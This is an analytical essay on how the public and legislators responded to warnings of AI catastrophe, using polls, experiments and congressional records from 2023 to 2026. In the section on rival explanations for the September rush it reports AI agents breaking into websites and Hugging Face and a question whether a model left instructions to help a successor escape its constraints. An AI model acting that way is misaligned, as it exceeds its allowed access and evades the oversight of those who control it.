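People can rate every concern as important when they don't have to choose between them, as participants in the Zurich headline experiments seem to have done when they rated the impact of AI's risks. Polls that make people choose get clearer answers. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

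In a YouGov poll earlier in 2026 that asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 41% of respondents were concerned that one would end the human race. About twice as many worried about misinformation (84%), personal privacy (83%), children's development (79%) and government surveillance (76%). The critics who proposed the distraction hypothesis in 2023 said several of these harms were likely to be forgotten.

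AI ranks low when voters have to weigh it against other national problems. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran between 29 May and 3 June. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. While 27% thought extinction by AI likely, 25% thought it likely and still left AI out of their top two. That leaves only about 2% who both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. They make up roughly one in 13 of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the one in 17 among all voters who ranked AI that high.

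It would be too harsh to conclude that the public doesn't care, since someone may believe that AI will probably end humanity in a century or two and still vote on the price of food. But the result is a serious problem for the idea that fear of extinction by itself pushes AI up the political agenda. The poll was also taken before September, and the autumn's news could have changed which issues people named as most important.

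In YouGov's second poll, in 2023, AI ranked fifth of nine possible ways for humanity to end, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

### Britain, Germany, Italy and Canada

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which covers the September warnings, reports that concern is growing in Britain too, so the American results aren't only a product of the approaching midterm elections.

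AI may be becoming a more partisan issue in the United States than in other countries. In March, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) published a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy that examined why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in rich democracies. Early that summer, American Democrats and Republicans still held similar views. In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist*, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

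Some of that widening could come from differences between pollsters. But it fits the split between liberals and conservatives on extinction risk, and President Trump had by then publicly resisted a slowdown. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), another poll from that month, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

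*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a preprint based on a survey of 6,056 Canadians and Americans, finds that a significant share of the public believes AI will harm consumers and replace workers' skills. These beliefs already line up with political preferences. If support for regulating AI becomes a matter of party loyalty, warnings could raise worry among one party's voters without making regulation any more likely to win a majority in the legislature.

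### Demand for rules

Most Americans wanted more regulation well before September 2026. In a national survey from February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65%, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May, 77% of registered voters told Fox News it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July survey that found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% backed independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down, and in the Reuters/Ipsos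 poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter rules.

The warnings of 2023 might have helped create this demand, but there is little evidence that they did. YouGov ran a small experiment on this in April 2023, as part of its second extinction poll. It randomly split 1,000 people into three groups and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

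| What the question included | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the proposal | 57% | 22% |
| The technology leaders' open letter and the fears it cited | 61% | 19% |
| The letter, its fears and its critics' objections | 60% | 20% |

Support for a pause was four points higher among people who were told about the warning. With about 333 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about seven points. People liked the idea of a pause whether or not they were told that experts were frightened.

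More recently, Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, also found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The policies it tested included a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis, tighter export controls on AI chips and more say for citizens over data centres. The firm also tried to persuade people to worry by citing warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

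If, as that result suggests, support for regulation doesn't depend on fear of catastrophe, campaigners gain few votes by spreading that fear, and their critics can't blame it for weakening support for other rules. The result also suggests that the gap in YouGov's data, where liberals grew more worried and conservatives did not, may partly reflect who delivered the warnings. Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

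### The Menon and Zhang experiment

Preparation involves more than regulation, and much of the polling on workers covers only whether they need protecting. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), political scientists Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University studied whether a warning makes people want retraining or income support. Their warning was about jobs, not extinction, so it should have been well suited to building support for these policies.

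They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted advances in machine learning and robotics which could replace people in many occupations, including software engineering, legal work, teaching and nursing. The three texts differed in when "transformative AI" would arrive: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group received no timeline. Everyone then did the following:

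- estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and how sure they were
- rated how much they worried about losing their job
- said whether they supported several policies, including retraining for workers, a universal basic income, limits on automation and more funding for AI research

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, the idea that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. By that theory, a forecast for 2026 should have alarmed people more than one for 2060.

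In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people who read a forecast about AI expected automation somewhat sooner, but their support for retraining and a basic income was essentially unchanged. The three groups that read a forecast were together modestly more concerned about unemployment caused by technology. Taken separately, only the group whose forecast gave the date 2060 was significantly more worried about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable.

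If the groups were of equal size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two of them would reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, and comparing all three forecast groups with the fourth would detect about 0.13. That may be why worry rose detectably only when the researchers pooled the groups, or for a single date. These thresholds also put a rough ceiling on the effect on policy views. The frightening health messages in the large 2015 analysis moved people by 0.29 on average. An effect that large would almost certainly have shown up here, but one of 0.05 would probably have been missed.

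These findings may not generalise far. By 2024 most people already expected AI to destroy jobs, so there was little room to persuade them. As UC Merced describes them, the forecasts set out a threat without recommending any remedy, and health researchers would expect that kind of message to fail. 2024 was also early, and Menon and Zhang acknowledge that a single survey can't track how people change over time. They also acknowledge that they didn't test whether people believed the experts.

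Voters in *The Argument*'s 2026 poll said they would back a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the widespread damage that people fear. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, doubts how much this conditional support means, since a basic income could be $15,000 or $50,000. The same voters opposed bans on automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Visible changes in a line of work may create more demand for protection than forecasts do.

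Wanting protection from AI doesn't have to mean wanting help to prepare for it. In the American and Canadian survey, beliefs about AI's winners and losers predicted support for policies that delay job loss. A worker who wants automation delayed for ten years may not be asking for a training course, and a politician could satisfy him without funding one.

### A public lecture at Harvard

Five headlines or a short text give people only brief exposure to an argument. On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard University spent about an hour on the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential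 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event.

About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Kestin and Soares asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

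| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most. No self-described experts moved upwards, though only two of them changed their answer. The newcomers are the interesting group because much of the public first heard the argument in 2023 or 2026.

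This audience was very different from the public, though. People who attend a talk on a book with that title already take the subject seriously. They put the risk at around 50% before Soares spoke, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5%. Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement was 93% before the talk and 96% afterwards, compared with 70% among American voters in July 2023 and about 40% among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The study also had no comparison group, people answered minutes after hearing the argument, and the speaker was one of the two researchers.

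The lecture shows that an hour of argument can change some willing listeners' estimates. Kestin and Soares didn't ask about bias, jobs or any specific policy, so the survey can't show whether people who became more afraid of extinction also wanted more done about anything else.

### What people did themselves

AI use grew along with worry about it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, and the share who never used it personally fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Some of this may be preparation, since a worker who fears being replaced by someone who uses AI has good reason to learn it. But people also use AI because their employer installs it or because it is handy for looking things up, and a poll on use doesn't separate these reasons.

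A better measure would be whether worried people took courses, changed their degrees or left jobs exposed to AI, but pollsters have asked about that far less often than about fear. An interview in the Associated Press's October story suggests why few people may have taken these steps. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his biggest worry about AI was losing his job, and he imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

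## Legislators after two waves of warnings

Twice since 2023, a surge of activity in Washington has followed a series of warnings about AI catastrophe. The first surge ended in a broad executive order, which a new president revoked less than fifteen months later. The second, in September 2026, produced many proposals, but Congress had enacted none of the best-known ones by early December. Most Americans already wanted stricter rules on AI before those proposals and before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so public demand alone doesn't explain when legislators act or which issues they take up.

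### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which he based on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three processes, or streams, that mostly run independently of one another:

- **Problems.** Officials come to see some condition as a problem because of a statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme.
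- **Policies.** Specialists in agencies, congressional offices, universities and lobby groups draft and redraft proposals for years, usually with little public notice.
- **Politics.** Elections, changes of administration, pressure groups and the national mood decide what officials want to be seen doing.

An issue is most likely to advance when someone joins a problem, a proposal and political support during a "policy window", a short period when action is possible. Suppose a bridge collapses, and an engineer in the transport department has spent six years on an inspection scheme that nobody would fund. She can now present the scheme as a response to the collapse, and a governor facing re-election may push it through in months. If nobody had written such a scheme, the governor might have held a hearing and appointed a committee, and by then people would have moved on.

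Kingdon also separated the agenda (the subjects officials attend to) from the alternatives (the options they seriously consider). Presidents, party leaders and the press mostly influence the agenda, while little-known specialists mostly influence the alternatives. A Nobel laureate's warning could therefore put AI on the agenda without affecting whether the resulting bill includes retraining. He also found that a dramatic event seldom moves an issue by itself. It usually has to confirm a worry that officials already have, or happen alongside similar events.

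His account allows for both crowding out and catalysis. Officials can handle only so many subjects at once, so subjects compete, but he also described spillover, in which success on one subject makes it easier to act on a similar one. The model explains past events better than it predicts future ones, because almost any failure can be attributed to a missing stream. Still, it suggests checking, after a warning, which proposals were already written and whether their supporters held power.

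### Congress and Bletchley in 2023

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare" in the long term. Altman's warning could have prompted him to consider a more practical problem, but he could equally have interpreted an unfamiliar warning as a familiar one.

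In July the same subcommittee heard Amodei and Yoshua Bengio. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects what the two men and others told policymakers. Amodei described a spectrum of problems, with a threat to humanity as a whole at the far end. Bengio said that loss of control could come within a few years. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, later said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction was too large to ignore. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so we can't tell from their collection how much time Congress spent on them.

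The Senate's AI forums give a rough idea of that. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine of them behind closed doors between September and December 2023. After a general opening session, the subjects were:

1. innovation
2. the workforce
3. high-impact uses, such as in finance and health care
4. elections and democracy
5. privacy and liability
6. transparency, copyright and intellectual property
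7. risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios"
8. national security

Only one of the Senate's nine forums dealt mainly with catastrophe, and others covered jobs, privacy and elections. This suggests that the warnings of 2023 did not crowd present harms off the Senate's agenda. The warnings may even have drawn attention to those harms by helping to prompt the forums, although ChatGPT alone might have been enough to do that.

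After the forums, in May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that encouraged committees to write laws on retraining and, as Wasil and Durgin note, to work out how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it would be. Congress passed no broad AI law on either subject. One of the few AI-related laws it did pass in the next year, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, dealt with a present harm, the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

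The British government's summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Four of its first-day roundtables were about risks:

| Roundtable on risks from | Kind of risk |
|---|---|
| Misuse of the most advanced AI, for example in biological or cyber attacks | Extreme |
| Unpredictable leaps in capability | Extreme |
| Loss of control | Extreme |
| Integrating advanced AI into society, including elections, bias and crime | Mostly present |

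At the summit, a single roundtable covered bias, elections, crime and global inequality. More than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter, co-organised by Britain's Trades Union Congress, that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. On the opening day Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, argued in a London speech for a wider meaning of "existential". If a faulty algorithm cuts an old man off from his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

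Extreme risks took up most of the time at the Bletchley summit, but it is harder to say whether they displaced other topics. Rishi Sunak's government called the summit because of the most advanced systems, and without the alarm of that spring there would probably have been no summit at which to discuss bias. The declaration signed by the United States, China and other governments singled out "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, but it also listed fairness, privacy and bias as matters to address. The fair complaint about Bletchley is that its organisers devoted most of the risk sessions at a rare gathering of ministers to one family of risks.

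### The executive order of October 2023

On 30 October, two days before Bletchley, President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also told agencies to act on discrimination in housing, benefits and criminal justice, strengthen privacy research, and support workers. Of the US government's actions after the first wave of warnings, this order looks most like a case of warnings speeding up practical preparation.

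The order's breadth fits Kingdon's account of policymaking. Specialists had done much of the drafting before AI reached the top of the agenda. The White House had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the government's standards agency had issued guidance on managing AI's risks in January 2023. Officials who cared about bias and officials who cared about bioweapons each had material to contribute. The order also needed no votes in a divided Congress.

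The provisions for workers were mostly instructions to study and advise:

| Biden's instruction | What followed |
|---|---|
| The Council of Economic Advisers should report on AI's effects on the labour market | It published a study in July 2024 |
| The Labor Department should assess whether unemployment insurance and other existing programmes could help workers whom AI displaced, and set out options, including new laws | Congress passed no such law before the order ended |
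| The Labor Department should publish principles and best practices for employers | It published principles in May 2024 and a longer guide that October |
| The Labor Department should explain how wage law applies when AI monitors or assists workers | It issued guidance in April 2024 |

The order's worker provisions did not retrain anyone. Employers could ignore the principles, and a president can't create a wage-insurance scheme without money from Congress. The provisions therefore hardly count as practical preparation, though the testing body that the Commerce Department set up in the same period does. The warnings may have helped get workers mentioned in the order without doing much else for them.

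Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to identify any actions they had taken under it that conflicted with his policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The second complaint fits the provisions on discrimination better than those on bioweapons, so a backlash against talk of extinction probably wasn't the reason for the repeal. Covering every risk in one order made the 2023 policy broad, but it also meant that a president could revoke all of it at once.

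### What state committees discussed

While Congress held forums, states set up committees to study AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulating AI* that 31 states had created one and that 18 of the committees had published a report. They recorded every risk that a report mentioned, however briefly, and sorted the risks with the same MIT repository that researchers had used to classify news stories. They then compared the reports with the 65 research documents behind the repository.

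| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| AI that works worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

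None of the 18 reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals, though all but one of the committees date from 2023 or 2024, when the first wave of warnings was at its height or still recent. Because the subject didn't come up, it can't have led the committees to neglect bias, so there is very little support here for the distraction hypothesis. There isn't much more for the catalysis hypothesis. Two of the 18 had "generative AI" in their titles, which suggests that ChatGPT prompted at least those two.

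If anything displaced concern about harm, it was enthusiasm about AI's benefits. On the researchers' scale for depth of discussion, the reports earned 83% of the available points for benefits in government services and 58% for risks. They mentioned no risks in agriculture. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. The most common remedies included teaching schoolchildren, workers and the public about AI, and many recommendations were for more study or another committee.

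The comparison is uneven because the repository's documents are meant to list risks and committee reports are not. With only 18 reports, each one shifts a percentage by more than five points. Committee reports also don't cover everything that state politicians did. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, and the state enacted a narrower law on the most powerful models in 2025. Still, one would expect committee reports to reflect a state's general thinking about AI, and extinction was absent from them.

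### September 2026

Coxon posted his warning on Tuesday 8 September 2026. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had left Anthropic after four months and given up his equity. Colleagues still at the company backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

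By that Friday dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. But Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings by company insiders, because it drew in lawmakers who seldom argued about AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, told a daytime talk show audience about a bill on "catastrophic risks".

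The leadership didn't share this urgency. The House had four working days left before a recess that would last past the election. On 13 September, Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes, and he signalled that he wouldn't. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) describes Democratic leaders repeating the demand on 17 September, the day the recess was due to start.

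The proposals from those weeks were of very different ages.

| Proposal | Main backers | Under way before 8 September? | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems | Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Yes | Restrict AI |
| A federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal | Yes | Restrict AI and build public capacity |
| The Frontier Act, a broad regulatory bill | Lori Trahan, Jay Obernolte | Yes | Restrict AI |
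| A bill on catastrophic risks | Ted Cruz, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar | Yes, though unpublished | Restrict AI |
| A ban on superintelligence, a pause and a new federal department | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Announced afterwards | Restrict AI and build public capacity |
| A select committee on AI | Ruben Gallego, Ted Lieu | Lieu had pitched it privately | Neither |
| A public fund owning half of the major AI companies | Bernie Sanders | Yes, from June | Help people adapt |

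Almost everything that legislators promoted after Coxon's post would restrict or inspect AI. The one proposal in the table that would help people adapt is a fund, proposed three months before the post. Sanders said in June that the fund could pay dividends to every American and support Medicare and education, much as Alaska shares its oil revenue. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), even Trump was interested in the government taking stakes in AI companies.

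In September, Sanders and Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary, describes a bill that would halt advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules, threaten offenders with up to 20 years in prison, and let the agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. The summary includes nothing for workers. In June, when voters were worried about jobs, Sanders had proposed a fund to provide income from AI; he proposed the ban when the news was about extinction. This is the closest the episode comes to visible crowding out, but it involves only one senator, who could easily want both, and the fund would also have given the government power over companies' decisions as well as money.

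The new agency and the Hawley-Blumenthal programme would count as practical preparation if they existed, but so far they are only bills.

One of the older proposals, the draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which could have taken protections away. The AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed that, as did the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, so campaigners on present harms and on extreme risk were on the same side.

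### Separating the warning from everything else

Most of those dates count against giving Coxon much credit. Congress was already working on AI in the summer. On 8 June, three months before the post, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) reported a growing number of bills, and Roll Call attributed that month's activity to public anxiety over jobs, communities and the environment. Thune, the Senate majority leader, told Reuters in late July that he had been working on his bill "for quite a while". The following events might have produced the September rush without any warning.

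Break-ins by AI agents are the strongest rival explanation for legislators' actions. On 10 August, four weeks before Coxon's post, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that House Democrats were asking OpenAI, among other things, whether one of its models had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. They also wanted AI chiefs to testify. In their September letter demanding a vote, Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites, and said these had removed lingering doubts about the danger. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, described the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

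Fear of layoffs helped start the June bills. If it had also driven the September rush, one would expect proposals for wage insurance or retraining, but legislators proposed kill switches, inspections and bans.

Worry about electricity bills influenced different people than the warnings about extreme risk did. Republican leaders dismissed those warnings but were willing to act on the cost of power. The AI-related bill that Johnson did plan to bring to the floor in September was a narrow one on data centres.

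Democrats were out of power and eight weeks from an election, and "action, not vacation" was as much a campaign line as a legislative demand. Many of them talked about AI as an issue for 2027. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that AI should be a top priority in the next Congress and that Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing.

The break-ins can explain what legislators demanded better than when they demanded it. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed them over the summer, but most of the public demands came in the nine days after 8 September. The break-ins had already worried legislators, and Coxon's post confirmed that worry when public attention was high, which fits Kingdon's point about dramatic events. Without the break-ins, his warning might have drawn a narrower response, as earlier insiders' warnings did. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the kill switch would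 still have existed without his warning, but fewer people would probably have talked about them. The proposed ban on superintelligence owes most to the warning, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass.

### After the midterms

The politics stream changed in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They take control on 3 January 2027, but Trump remains president and can veto bills.

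On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper's office (2026) released a letter in which the Colorado Democrat pressed the candidates for Senate leader to make AI a priority. He begins with young people who can't get a start in their careers, families' energy bills and farmers short of water, before turning to experts' fears of a catastrophe. Raising all these risks in one paragraph is what catalysis would look like. But his specific remedies are outside evaluation of AI models, measures against cyber and biological threats, rules to hold companies accountable, competition, and perhaps a ban on AI that improves itself without human control. He names "affordability" as a general aim but doesn't propose retraining or income support.

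Kingdon's distinction between agenda and alternatives explains that gap. By late 2026 legislators could choose among several written proposals on dangerous models, because specialists had been drafting them since the first wave. A senator who wanted to help graduates find a first job had far fewer proposals to choose from. The warnings may have contributed to this by drawing drafting effort towards extreme risks for three years. But fear of job losses grew sharply only in 2025 and 2026, so specialists also had less time to draft proposals on jobs.

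A select committee might help with this or make it worse. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan one at the end of September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper thought such a committee could keep a constant spotlight on the subject. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, published *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, which argues for a joint committee of both chambers on the grounds that automated AI research endangers the world. The same idea came up in 2025 in the Axios article about Amodei's warning on jobs. A committee's founding purpose would greatly affect whether it held any hearings on unemployment.

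Other technology issues were also competing for legislators' attention. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the technology inquiries that lawmakers say they will open. Its ten categories include AI companies, data centres, surveillance, Elon Musk's businesses, and the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive faced a hostile Senate hearing in early December over chips smuggled to China. No category covers workers or schools. This is weak evidence that legislators are neglecting those subjects, since committees investigate companies and officials more readily than they investigate unemployment. But it suggests that in 2027 concerns about jobs will compete for attention with inquiries into Nvidia at least as much as with warnings about extinction.

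In the Republicans' last weeks in charge, the House Science Committee held a hearing on how AI improves American lives (*Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 1 December 2026). Three days later, by contrast, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) opened its account of the incoming Democratic majority's plans with unauthorised cyberattacks and the fear that AI might escape human control.

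### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Some critics think the warnings benefit the companies they appear to accuse. The media scholar Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the AI industry needs people to believe in its product's power because it is spending cash quickly and OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering a stock-market listing. On his account, people who believe AI could wipe out civilisation would also believe it can handle their email. He allows that the danger may be real too, and says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

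Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, believes that Coxon and his colleagues are sincere. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he argues that a decade of such warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect that companies spending so heavily might want a slowdown for financial reasons. They ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws.

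Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". He also gave up his shares, which is better evidence than his denial. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, which would stop their employers' most advanced work and could dissolve a company that evaded the ban. Marketing is an unlikely motive for that endorsement. Serazio's own research doesn't quite fit his argument either. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs, which suggests that the companies prefer to present AI as helpful when they pay for advertising.

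A sincere warning can still raise a share price, but neither Serazio nor Marcus shows that this happened. Testing the idea would mean comparing investment or sales after warnings with investment or sales after new models, which is hard because warnings and new models often arrive together. The argument had the same problem in 2023, when ChatGPT explained the boom at least as well as the pause letter did.

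The charge has a political use, whatever its merits. In his hoax post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He took this as proof that something was wrong with the story, while Serazio sees a sales pitch.

### Do extreme predictions cost speakers credibility?

A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) returns to the distraction hypothesis of three years earlier, arguing that people who believe the doomsayers blindly may miss the risk of economic or social upheaval.

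The broader reaction in September is some evidence the other way. An insider who resigns may be more believable than a chief executive who keeps building, and Republicans such as Moran, who wanted AI "to flourish", responded to Coxon without accepting his forecast. But much of the right dismissed him. Marcus, who is not an ally, complained that people were spreading falsehoods about Coxon's career and painting him as a Democratic operative. A warning with a date can also backfire later. Coxon said that AI developers believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If 2031 arrives uneventfully, some legislators will remember this as a failed prediction, although he said only that it could happen.

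Companies can damage their credibility through the laws they propose as well as through their predictions. In October, a draft AI bill written by Anthropic leaked. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) noted that the company had long been seen as the safety-minded one. Legislators who had taken its warnings seriously now had reason to question the remedies it proposed.

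But disbelief doesn't always stop a legislator from acting. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported a select committee on AI. The lawmaker said it would be a waste to have staff learn about AI in depth when a committee could "do that work for me".

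## Preparing workers and schools

Retraining, income support and better schooling are the most direct help a government can offer people whose work or studies AI disrupts. As of early December 2026, the United States had no large programme for workers displaced by AI. But governments had several reasons to wait that were unrelated to the warnings, and some of those reasons predated ChatGPT.

### What parliaments said about AI and work

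Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, counted how often politicians talk about AI and automation in relation to work. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, given between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for words about AI and automation in many languages found 19,411 candidates. They then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that linked the technology to work, and its classifications matched a human reader's on 97.8% of a test sample of 538.

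| Speeches | 2023 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About AI, as a share of all speeches | 1.06% | 1.70% |
| About work, as a share of the AI speeches | 18.0% | 33.8% |
| About AI and work, as a share of all speeches | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| About AI but not work, as a share of all speeches | 0.87% | 1.13% |

The third row is the product of the first two. The share of speeches about AI and work roughly tripled, but only to about one in 175. Speeches about AI and other topics grew by less than a third, so work accounts for about 60% of the total increase.

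Chueri and Törnberg did not measure talk of extinction, but nearly all of it must be in the bottom row, along with privacy, defence and deepfakes. It therefore can't have grown much as a share of all speeches unless it displaced those subjects. Work may have had a small share of the debate in 2023 because the first wave of warnings was then at its height, or because fewer people feared for their jobs that year. Monthly counts of speeches about extinction and work might show which, but nobody seems to have published any.

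The speeches are more informative about what politicians wanted to do.

| Response | Share of all responses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and help with adopting AI | 55.2% | infrastructure, support for firms |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | safeguards at work, moratoria, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | reskilling, AI literacy |
| Compensation | 2.3% | unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter hours |

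Even within regulation, the largest topic was copyright and the protection of creative work, ahead of safeguards against job losses. About a quarter of the responses about training concerned schools and future skills, or roughly 5% of all responses.

Economists and political scientists had expected new technology to produce demands for compensation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI may not yet have created enough losers to organise around such demands. Their figures also give an indirect test of whether talk of extinction pushed income support out of the debate. That talk has been loudest in English-speaking countries, so if it had this effect, compensation should be rarer there than elsewhere, but compensation was marginal almost everywhere. The parties disagreed sharply about what AI means for workers. In speeches that took a clear view, the radical left called AI a threat about nine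 times in ten, while parties of the right, including the radical right, spoke of opportunity at least 80% of the time.

Taiwan and Singapore talked about AI and work the most, and the overall pattern held when the researchers excluded both. But speeches are a poor guide to laws, which also depend on coalitions, courts, unions and civil servants.

### Why jobs reached the American agenda late

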